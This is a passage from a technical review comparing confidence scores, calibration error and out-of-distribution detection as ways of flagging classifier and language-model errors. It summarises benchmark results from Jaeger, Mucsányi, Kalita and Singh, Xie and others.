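Jaeger and colleagues ran a wider comparison of methods from misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation, four fields that had mostly used separate tests. Their six datasets included wildlife photographs, tissue slides and street-view house numbers. They tested small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and used AURC as their main measure.

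The comparisons tested confidence scores on familiar images, images corrupted by blur or noise, new subclasses (such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal) and new classes.

A softmax score, sometimes averaged over dropout runs, was generally the best or close to it on familiar images, corrupted images and new subclasses. OOD methods had an advantage mainly on new classes. The vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 shows this reversal when softmax is compared with the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an input lies from the nearest class in the internal representation, allowing for how widely the training examples spread in each direction. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

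| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Accuracy on familiar images was 91.6% with either score, so the gap between 14.2 and 21.4 comes from how the scores rank the images. AUROC was 90.3% for softmax and 83.0% for the Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-10 as the new classes, the order reversed, with 91.9% for softmax and 94.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. A researcher who tested only on those new classes would have chosen the Mahalanobis distance, which was clearly worse at catching errors on familiar images.

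More than half of the images in the CIFAR-10 test came from new classes, where every answer is wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 189. The much higher AURC values on new classes therefore don't mean that both scores became useless. Jaeger and colleagues also removed the familiar images that the network had misclassified, so in this test the scores only had to separate the correctly classified ones from images of new classes. The results for house numbers show that the Mahalanobis distance didn't win on every set of new classes.

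Softmax also did much worse than ConfidNet on one familiar dataset, the tissue slides. ConfidNet raised the convolutional network's AUROC there from 89.2% to 95.6% and halved its AURC, while accuracy stayed at 94.0%. Results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs, but Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten of them. On the wildlife photographs, ConfidNet's AUROC was only 70.8%, against 89.1% for softmax. The choice of score can therefore matter a lot on a particular dataset, even though no score was consistently best. A pathology laboratory that tested ConfidNet on its own slides might have found that it detected errors much better than softmax.

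A perfect OOD detector would also flag some good results and miss some failures in segmentation, where a network outlines structures in a scan instead of naming a class. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that networks segmented some scans from a changed distribution well but failed on several familiar scans of kidney tumours and Covid patients.

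### Did better-calibrated scores rank errors better?

Jaeger and colleagues also measured ECE for each score, which makes it possible to check calibration against failure detection across methods. Their results for the vision transformer on familiar images look bad for calibration as a proxy:

| Score | CIFAR-100: ECE | AUROC, % | Wildlife: ECE | AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.06 | 90.3 | 0.19 | 86.5 |
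| Entropy | 0.04 | 90.3 | 0.10 | 86.7 |
| Maximum logit | 0.02 | 84.5 | 0.06 | 81.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.02 | 83.0 | 0.05 | 67.7 |

On the wildlife photographs, the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest calibration error of the four but was by far the worst at ranking errors. Its calibration error can't be compared fairly with softmax's, because Jaeger and colleagues applied Platt scaling only to scores whose natural range goes beyond 0 to 1. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability without changing the order. Distances and logits need this conversion before they can serve as probabilities. Jaeger and colleagues warn against comparing the ECE values because the softmax score got no such correction.

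Entropy can also exceed 1 with this many classes, so the last three rows of the table should have had the same treatment. Among those three, lower calibration error still goes with worse ranking. One likely reason is that a score that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones is easy to calibrate. The fitted curve will be nearly flat, so every answer will get a confidence close to the overall accuracy, almost as in the constant model from the earlier example.

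The results differ among scores that already lie between 0 and 1. For the convolutional networks, these were softmax, softmax averaged over dropout runs, ConfidNet, and three scores from methods that train the network to indicate uncertainty. On five of the six datasets, the better-calibrated of these scores tended to detect errors better, with rank correlations between low ECE and high AUROC of about 0.6 to nearly 1. On the tissue slides, the correlation was about zero. ConfidNet was worse calibrated than softmax there, with an ECE of 0.05 against 0.01, but detected errors much better.

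This check provides only limited evidence because each correlation rests on six scores, the published ECE values have only two decimal places, and some scores come from differently trained networks. It does suggest that the usefulness of calibration error as a guide depends on which scores an engineer compares. Calibration error was a fair guide among scores built as probabilities, but misleading among scores that had to be converted to probabilities first.

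### Nineteen methods on the same kind of network

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) took the measurements missing from the medical benchmark, using ordinary photographs instead. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on 13 tasks, including failure detection, calibration and OOD detection. On ImageNet they compared only 18 because one method was too unstable. They started every method from a pretrained ResNet-50 and ran the best settings with five random seeds.

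Most methods had an AUROC for errors within 1.4 points of the ordinary network's. The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling greatly improved calibration, as measured by ECE, but were no better than the ordinary network at ranking errors. Both methods used validation images to adjust their confidence, which helps explain the improved calibration. Bernhardt and colleagues lacked this direct comparison between gains in calibration and gains in failure detection.

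The Mahalanobis method was the best at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection but couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar images. The OOD images were corrupted photographs of familiar kinds of objects, and the method had been trained to detect corruptions of the same strength as the test's. Its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one level stronger. The result is therefore good evidence that a specialised detector can be useless for catching errors on familiar images, but weaker evidence that it can detect unfamiliar images in general.

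Two evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, had considerably better AUROC than softmax for separating errors from correct predictions, but they were less accurate. The advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required the methods to have similar accuracy. A developer who looked only at AUROC could therefore have chosen a system that made more mistakes because it was better at flagging them.

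Some researchers hope to avoid such conflicts by splitting uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input, for example when a photograph is blurred or shows two objects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, for example when it has seen few similar images. A good measure of aleatoric uncertainty might catch in-domain errors, and a good measure of epistemic uncertainty might catch OOD inputs. But Mucsányi and colleagues applied the standard formula for this split to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two measures, so they mostly flagged the same images. Jaeger and colleagues had also found no clear specialisation among scores based on dropout. Combining two separate methods looked more promising, because the rank correlation between the Mahalanobis score and the ordinary network's uncertainty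 was only 0.15.

Across all the methods, calibration, failure detection and the other measures were correlated to some extent, except for OOD detection, which didn't correlate with the rest. This fits the mixed evidence on calibration, which seems to predict failure detection loosely when many methods are compared, but not reliably for any particular method.

Mucsányi and colleagues also found that rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 often didn't hold on ImageNet. For nine of the 13 tasks, the rank correlation between the two datasets was 0.5 or lower. Much of the evidence that particular training methods harm failure detection comes from CIFAR, so the same methods may not be the worst on larger datasets.

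### Networks that do well at everything

The case for the proxies is stronger when an engineer is choosing between trained networks than between scores. Galil and colleagues studied 523 ImageNet classifiers and found a group of vision transformers that beat all the other networks at both ranking errors and calibration. One of them could answer 47% of the ImageNet images with 99% accuracy. In a companion study, these transformers were also the best at detecting new classes. An engineer who picked a network from this group for any one of the three properties would have got the other two as well.

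The transformer design alone doesn't explain this, because other transformers with different training did much worse. Galil and colleagues couldn't identify what made the successful training work, but they found that distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, almost always improved AUROC and usually improved ECE. It helped even when the imitated network was much worse on both measures.

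An earlier comparison on ImageNet also found methods that did well on both familiar and unfamiliar classes. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) tested eight algorithms with four measures for familiar classes and three for unfamiliar ones. The two best options for both were ensembles of ordinary networks and MIMO, a single network that learns to make several predictions at once.

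Yet even on the networks that Galil and colleagues studied, changing the score could improve one property and harm another. Dropout sampling with 30 runs performed well on new classes in the companion study, but it consistently had a lower AUROC for detecting errors than the same network's softmax score. A network can be good at all three tasks because its internal representation is good, but a new score computed from the same network doesn't bring that advantage.

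### Does the softmax baseline still hold?

The softmax baseline still holds up in tests from late 2026, at least for unaltered images and scores that need only one run of the network. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) ran 201 evaluations of convolutional networks and vision transformers to test the idea that a network's answer is probably unreliable if a tiny rotation or a little noise changes it. Their consistency score combines how often the answer stays the same across six such alterations with how much the confidence changes.

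The table shows AUROC, in per cent, for detecting the errors of four convolutional networks. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and only the last layer was trained on the new task. The margin is the gap between the two largest logits.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 photographs | Scenes | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.3 | 95.0 | 89.2 | 77.8 |
| Margin | 88.3 | 95.0 | 89.1 | 77.3 |
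| Entropy | 87.3 | 94.0 | 88.4 | 78.2 |
| Maximum logit | 81.3 | 91.0 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Energy | 79.4 | 89.0 | 68.6 | 76.7 |
| Consistency | 80.2 | 91.8 | 86.1 | 69.3 |

Energy and the maximum logit, two scores designed for OOD detection, again did worse than softmax, especially on the scenes. Kalita and Singh attribute the poor energy results partly to the training, which left the overall size of the logits poorly calibrated. The consistency score did worse than softmax in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, although it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

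A short argument explains why consistency adds so little. For a small change to flip the answer, the fall in the winning logit plus the rise in a rival's logit must at least equal the margin. The sum of those two movements can't exceed √2 times the overall size of the change in the logits, so a flip requires

margin ≤ √2 × size of the change in the logits.

The softmax score already reflects most of the information in the margin. Consistency can add information only if wrong answers move more than right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh measured this and found that the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely above chance.

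The comparisons did find one method that beat softmax on familiar images. For 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from start to finish, averaging the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image raised AUROC from 92.0% to 93.9%. Averaging can give a better estimate of the true class probabilities, whereas counting disagreements mostly duplicates the information in the margin. On another set of 13 networks, averaging only tied with softmax, at 86.5%.

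*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for feature distances. On a ten-class photograph task, the distance from an image to the training data predicted errors to some extent, but less well than softmax or entropy. Adding the distance to those two scores made error detection worse. This was a single run with one ResNet-18, so it adds only a little evidence. The larger comparisons also used fairly modest networks by current standards, and softmax could have stronger competitors on the largest vision models.

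Consistency was much more useful when someone had deliberately manipulated the image. Kalita and Singh made tiny changes to images to push the 14 CIFAR-10 networks towards wrong answers. At the smallest change they tested, the consistency scores separated normal images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 83%. The AUROC for softmax was 37%, worse than chance, because the attacked images tended to get higher confidence. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by also making the wrong answer stable, but far fewer attacks then succeed.

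## Are language models calibrated without knowing which answers are wrong?

A language model can be well calibrated even if its confidence does little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Some other models are fairly good at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but are much too confident overall. Studies of language models mostly use ordinary questions and don't check whether the model saw similar ones in training, so it is less clear than with images which inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

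### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can get a confidence score from these probabilities or from the model's internal activations. They can also get one by asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct, or by comparing its answers to the same question asked several times.

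The simplest confidence score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. It can be low for a right answer because the model splits its probability among many wordings. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, therefore divide the answer's probability by the total for all the valid options. If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" has 0.1, the confidence in "yes" is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. For open questions, they ask the model whether its own answer is correct and apply the same formula to "Yes" and "No". With Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, this division raised the average AUROC over seven tasks from 0.538 to 0.748 without retraining.

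A user can ask a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, even when the developer gives no access to probabilities. But the result depends heavily on how the user asks. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three formats on five small Qwen2.5 models. The models gave a number, picked one of five verbal labels, or chose whether to answer or pass, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between the three formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In 13,121 of 15,000 responses the number was 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 27% of those same questions when they could lose points for errors. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that the choice of scale also affects newer models, including GPT-5.2.

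*Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026) compared the confidence models stated before and after solving a problem. In most domains, the confidence stated afterward was better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.79.

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to run it several times with some randomness and measure how often its answers agree. Semantic entropy, a common version of this method, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and a model that keeps making the same mistake still gets a high agreement score.

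A probe is a small classifier that developers train on the model's internal activations, usually to predict whether an answer is right. It adds almost no computation to each answer, but it requires access to the activations and a set of questions with known answers.

### The cost in right answers

Yona, Geva and Matias, in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use a simulation to show the effect of weak discrimination. They generated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, and drew confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong. They then recalibrated the scores until the calibration error was about 0.014. The AUROC was 0.71, which by the spread formula given earlier means that two random answers differed in confidence by only about 0.16 on average.

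The simulated system withholds every answer below a threshold. To cut errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, it has to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only from an AUROC of 0.95. For 1,000 questions, of which the model would answer 750 correctly, the figures work out as follows:

| AUROC | Right answers discarded | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Wrong share of answers given |
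|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 390 | 360 | 50 | 12% |
| 0.85 | about 210 | about 540 | 50 | 8% |
| 0.95 | fewer than 38 | more than 712 | 50 | under 7% |

The last column differs from 5% because Yona and colleagues count errors as a share of all questions, including the ones the system declines. In the first case, about one in eight of the answers a user sees would be wrong. Selective risk, as defined earlier, counts errors only among accepted answers. Reducing it to 5% with the same two distributions would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers. This figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions near the top of the scale, so it is more useful as a warning about the definition than as a forecast for any real model.

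The simulation doesn't represent any particular language model, although its scores imitate confidence profiles from an earlier study. To judge how realistic an AUROC of 0.71 is, Yona and colleagues reviewed published values and found that most lay between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. In one study they cite, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. In another, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and in a third, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Those two models date from 2023 and 2024, so the range doesn't measure how current models perform. Xie and colleagues later fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that exceeded that range, reaching 0.91 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, though Yona and colleagues are mainly concerned with much more obscure facts.

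They suspect that models lack the information needed to separate all their errors from their right answers. They cite errors that models make with high confidence, and truthfulness probes that work on one dataset but poorly on another. They also plot models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, and find no model that answers most questions correctly while making few errors. The SimpleQA Verified result is weaker evidence, because a model's refusal rate depends partly on how its developer trained it. A separate confidence score might have picked out more of the errors.

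The loss of right answers also depends on requiring the system to either answer plainly or stay silent. Yona and colleagues prefer that it express doubt. If a well-calibrated system has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, withholding them removes 40 errors and 60 right answers, while hedging keeps all 100 and warns the reader. The reader still can't tell which 40 are wrong, and hedging every answer equally would recreate the constant-confidence model.

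Clear expressions of doubt could still help, because readers are poor at spotting errors on their own. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. When people read the models' usual explanations and rated their own confidence in the answers, their ratings had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

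### Similar calibration, different resolution

Ghosh and colleagues tested real models on factual questions and mathematics problems, comparing stated confidence, a probe and agreement among ten answers. The three signals had expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043. The largest difference was well within the margin of error, so ECE alone did not distinguish the signals.

These three figures came from different sets of questions, however, because not every signal was usable for every model and task. Ghosh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 842 questions for which they had all three. They also measured resolution, which comes from another way of splitting the Brier score:

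Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability here is the calibration loss. Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the overall accuracy, and is the same for every score attached to the same answers. Resolution measures how far accuracy varies between confidence levels:

resolution = Σ (bin's share of all predictions) × (accuracy in bin − overall accuracy)².

A constant score has a resolution of zero. The earlier two-level model, with 95% accuracy on four-fifths of its answers and 20% on the rest, has a resolution of 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.09. The maximum resolution equals the uncertainty, which is 0.16 for that model. Uncertainty minus resolution equals the grouping loss plus the irreducible loss from the earlier three-part split.

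On the 842 matched questions, the models were right 28% of the time, so the highest possible resolution was 0.202.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Share of highest possible | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 16% | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 25% | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 31% | 0.147 |

The ECEs are now further apart, and the signals with lower ECE have lower resolution. Agreement has nearly twice the calibration error of stated confidence, but it also has twice the resolution and the best Brier score. Choosing a signal by ECE would mean picking the one that separates right and wrong answers least. This is a problem for proposals such as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) if evaluators report only ECE.

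Stated confidence has a low ECE largely because it was recalibrated. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and task. Afterward, stated confidence never rose above 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations behind the matched comparison. As with the Mahalanobis distance earlier, a score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones is easy to calibrate.

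The matched questions come from only ten of the study's 30 combinations of model and task, all using models from one family with at most 7 billion parameters. Part of each signal's resolution probably reflects differences in difficulty between the ten combinations, because even giving every question in a combination the same score would separate easy tasks from hard ones. The comparison between signals is still fair because all three were tested on the same questions, but the figures may overstate how well any of them finds errors within one task.

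### Is there a trade-off?

The results on the matched questions might suggest that better ranking comes at the expense of calibration. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) report a "persistent trade-off" of this kind in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before the final answer. Their benchmark contains 347,496 of these chains from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained most of the confidence methods on ten datasets and tested them on six others covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning.

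Five of the methods show the range of results:

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier that reads the whole solution (ETTIN) | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| The same, with added information about the steps (ETTIN-HGA) | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| Simple graph network on internal states | 0.653 | 0.150 |
| Probe applied step by step | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |

The method with the best calibration has an AUROC only 0.002 below the highest, a gap far smaller than the variation between models. Across the ten methods in the main results, the rank correlation between low ECE and high AUROC is about 0.8, so the better-calibrated methods mostly ranked answers better too. Khanmohammadi and colleagues plot calibration against discrimination and point out that no method reaches the top right corner, which represents perfection on both measures. This doesn't mean that improving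 one requires worsening the other.

When the researchers tuned the methods for AUROC alone, calibration was often very poor, so they switched to a target that weighted AUROC at 60% and calibration at 40%. This suggests that good ranking doesn't automatically produce good calibration, but that a developer who aims for both can usually get both. However, none of the methods was strong, and the best AUROC on datasets they had not trained on was only 0.67. The benchmark left out agreement among repeated answers because of its cost.

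### Good ranking with overconfident scores

Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven tasks and found many with the opposite profile from the simulation. Average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, but average ECE was between 0.11 and 0.26. On TriviaQA, Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.775 and an ECE of 0.411, so its confidence was useful for ranking answers but not as a probability that an answer was correct.

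Some researchers blame poor calibration on reinforcement learning, which most developers now use in the last stage of training. It rewards a model for good answers, which keeps raising the probability of whatever gets slightly more reward until most probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Ordinary supervised training on example answers instead teaches the model to match how often each answer occurs. To test this explanation, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B further on the same data in three ways: supervised training, reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

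| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, school maths | ECE, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.773 | 0.069 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 | 0.897 | 0.030 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 | 0.799 | 0.052 |
| Preference optimisation | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.629 | 0.047 |

The first three numerical columns are averages over all seven tasks. Supervised training greatly improved both calibration and discrimination. Preference optimisation lowered ECE but worsened discrimination, especially on school mathematics, where AUROC fell by 0.14. Someone monitoring only ECE would have missed this decline. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. When an overconfident model gets more answers right, the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrinks, even if its confidence is no better at showing which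 answers are wrong.

The supervised training covered the same seven tasks as the test and included practice at judging answers. The gain may be smaller on other kinds of questions.

Better calibration also had a practical benefit. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up background text whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few scores lay in between. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so the developer could control how often the system looked up text. Looking up 58% of the questions gave 95% of the possible gain in accuracy.

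### When both improve, and when both get worse

Probes can improve both measures, but not always by the same amount. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast of a real event or its answer to a competition mathematics problem would be right. The table compares the forecast probes with the model's stated confidence, and the mathematics probes with the best other score on each measure.

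| Model and task | AUROC, probe | AUROC, other | ECE, probe | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B trained for calibration, mathematics | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The probe halved the first model's calibration error but did not help find its wrong forecasts. It improved both measures in the second and third rows, while in the last row it ranked answers better but had slightly worse calibration. The mathematics probes were trained and tested on different collections of problems, so the last two rows include some distribution shift. For another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe raised AUROC from 0.669 to 0.768, but the gain was no longer statistically clear after Sarfati and colleagues removed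 cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, found similarly mixed results when they trained models to judge their own solutions. Each model attempts mathematics problems and is then trained on its correct solutions and on the right "yes" or "no" verdict for every solution, correct or not. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.797 and ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.131. For the 4-billion-parameter version, AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.835, but ECE also rose, from 0.093 to 0.137. The smallest version, with 1.7 billion parameters, had the largest gain in AUROC, from 0.408 to 0.637, and the largest loss of calibration, with ECE rising from 0.101 to 0.297. Temperature scaling then reduced its ECE to 0.079.

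Before this training, the two smaller models had almost the same ECE (0.101 and 0.093), but one ranked its answers worse than chance while the other had an AUROC of 0.676.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) also reports consistent improvements in both calibration and discrimination, in this case for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. Its method computes confidence from the whole course of a task, including how the model's uncertainty changes along the way.

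In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 how likely it was that the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 200 cases. Saka compared these direct estimates with a pipeline that scores each paragraph of the facts separately and combines the scores using several statistical methods. Both measures got worse with the pipeline for GPT-5.5, with AUROC falling from 0.851 to 0.783 and ECE rising from 0.205 to 0.463. The 95% intervals for the two AUROCs (0.80 to 0.90 and 0.72 to 0.84) overlap, so the drop may be partly chance. For Claude Opus 4.8, AUROC barely changed, but ECE rose by about as much as it did for GPT-5.5. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, attributes the calibration loss to the pipeline's assumed violation rate of about 90%, when the rate in the sample was 50%.

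The AUROC in this experiment measures how well the scores separate violations from other cases, not right answers from wrong ones. A violation probability of 0.05 ranks near the bottom, even though it is a confident prediction of "no violation". The drop in AUROC therefore doesn't show that the pipeline was worse at flagging its own errors.

### Do newer models do better?

Some newer models do better, but progress is uneven. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.765, but GPT-5.4 reached only 0.649, below two smaller open models from the same company. The tests ran in March and April 2026, so they don't cover the strongest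 models of late 2026.

The best of these values is only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.78 measured for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, though the tests were different. The newer models also leave fewer wrong answers to catch. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95% of the questions correctly.

A newer model can have a higher AUROC because it corrects its predecessor's confident errors, even if it doesn't flag the remaining ones any better. Cacioli separated these two effects by tracking the questions that an earlier model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771, mainly because the newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly. Its confidence hardly fell on the ones it still got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of its predecessor's confident errors, but its average confidence on the rest fell from 89 to 81. For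 a user who wants warnings about errors, this drop in confidence is more useful than the corrected answers.

An overall AUROC can also hide subjects in which a model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall and 0.889 on applied and professional questions, but only 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than chance. A model that does well with one kind of confidence may also do badly with another. Twenty of the models also took a test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer, and their AUROCs on the two tests had a rank correlation of zero.

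Cacioli measured only discrimination. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured both discrimination and calibration in 15 models working as agents. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks that require web searches and other tools, calibration improved over successive model generations while discrimination stagnated or fell. We would expect this pattern if developers corrected overconfidence without giving the models better information about individual errors.

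Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All were overconfident, but most predicted success better than chance. Newer and larger models generally had no better discrimination, except in the Claude family, and this exception fits Cacioli's results for Claude Opus.

### Does recognising unanswerable questions help?

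An unanswerable question, such as one about a detail the supplied text doesn't mention, resembles an image from a new class, because any definite answer to it is wrong. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found a pattern in models' internal activations that identifies such questions and generalizes to other datasets of unanswerable questions better than earlier methods. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but often fail to decline unsolvable ones.

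Neither result shows that the same information would catch wrong answers to answerable questions. A detector could flag every unanswerable question and still accept all of these errors, just as the perfect OOD detector accepted the misclassified frog.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It used 4,000 answerable factual questions from the PopQA dataset. Three models declined most of them and answered only 11% to 21% correctly. A probe for questions that a model can't answer flagged the models' uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than their confident ones. The probe therefore gave some warning of errors on these questions, but mainly where the model was already unsure. It separated uncertain errors from confident ones no better than a simple measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens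 of the answer.

A probe may also respond to the kind of question more than to the model's knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its repeated answers to a question would disagree. For factual questions, they compared each probe, at the first layer where it became informative, with a simple classifier that used only the words in the question. The probe did no better in nine of 11 cases. Such a probe could flag questions about obscure people as risky, but it would have little basis for predicting which of two similar questions the model will get wrong.

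## When can calibration or out-of-distribution detection stand in for failure detection?

Calibration can stand in for failure detection when a model is overconfident on some recognisable kinds of input but not others, because correcting each kind separately also improves how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can stand in for it when many inputs come from classes the model never learned. A good ranking can't replace calibration when someone uses the confidence value itself.

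### Uses that need the number itself

Calibration can most clearly stand in for failure detection when a decision weighs one loss against another. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without it has a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is *p*, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − *p*) with the umbrella and 0.9 × *p* without it, so it is worth carrying whenever *p* is at least 0.1. Nobody knows the true chance of rain, but someone with only a calibrated forecast should still use the cut-off of 0.1, and the forecast will correctly predict their average loss.

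This is true even of the forecaster from earlier who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. Someone who trusts her will carry an umbrella every day, at an average cost of 0.07, compared with 0.27 for leaving it at home. If she announced 5% every morning instead, her forecasts would be no worse at separating wet days from dry ones, but the same person would leave the umbrella at home and incur the higher cost. So calibration can be useful even when the AUROC is 0.5.

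A calibrated forecast can also serve several people at once. Gopalan and Hu mention someone planning a party and someone deciding whether to turn off the sprinklers, who need different cut-offs because their costs differ. Each can work out a cut-off from those costs alone. If the forecast only ranked the days, each would need a record of past forecasts and weather to find the right cut-off. However, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) shows that calibration guarantees the best result only among policies that put a threshold on the same forecast. To guarantee the best result among all possible series of decisions, every forecast would have to be 0 or 1 and right.

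Calibration also matters when combining models, because their confidences may not be comparable even if each model ranks its own answers very well. Suppose one model labels a scan benign with a confidence of 0.95, but is right only 70% of the time at that level. A second model labels it malignant with a confidence of 0.85 and is right 85% of the time at that level. A system that picks the answer with the higher confidence will pick the less reliable one.

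Jaeger and colleagues mostly argue that failure detection doesn't need calibration, but they name another use for it, judging whether a classifier suits a whole new dataset. If a classifier is calibrated on 1,000 unlabelled scans and its confidence averages 0.93, a hospital can expect about 70 errors without labelling anything. However, the hospital can't check whether the classifier is calibrated on the new scans without labels.

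### Does calibration get errors flagged?

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that every benchmark result for a language model should come with a calibration score. They reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave calibration, although the earlier GPT-4 report had. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat missing calibration as a gap in the method. Measuring calibration would take little extra work, because most benchmarks already check whether each answer is right, and the only other thing needed is a confidence score.

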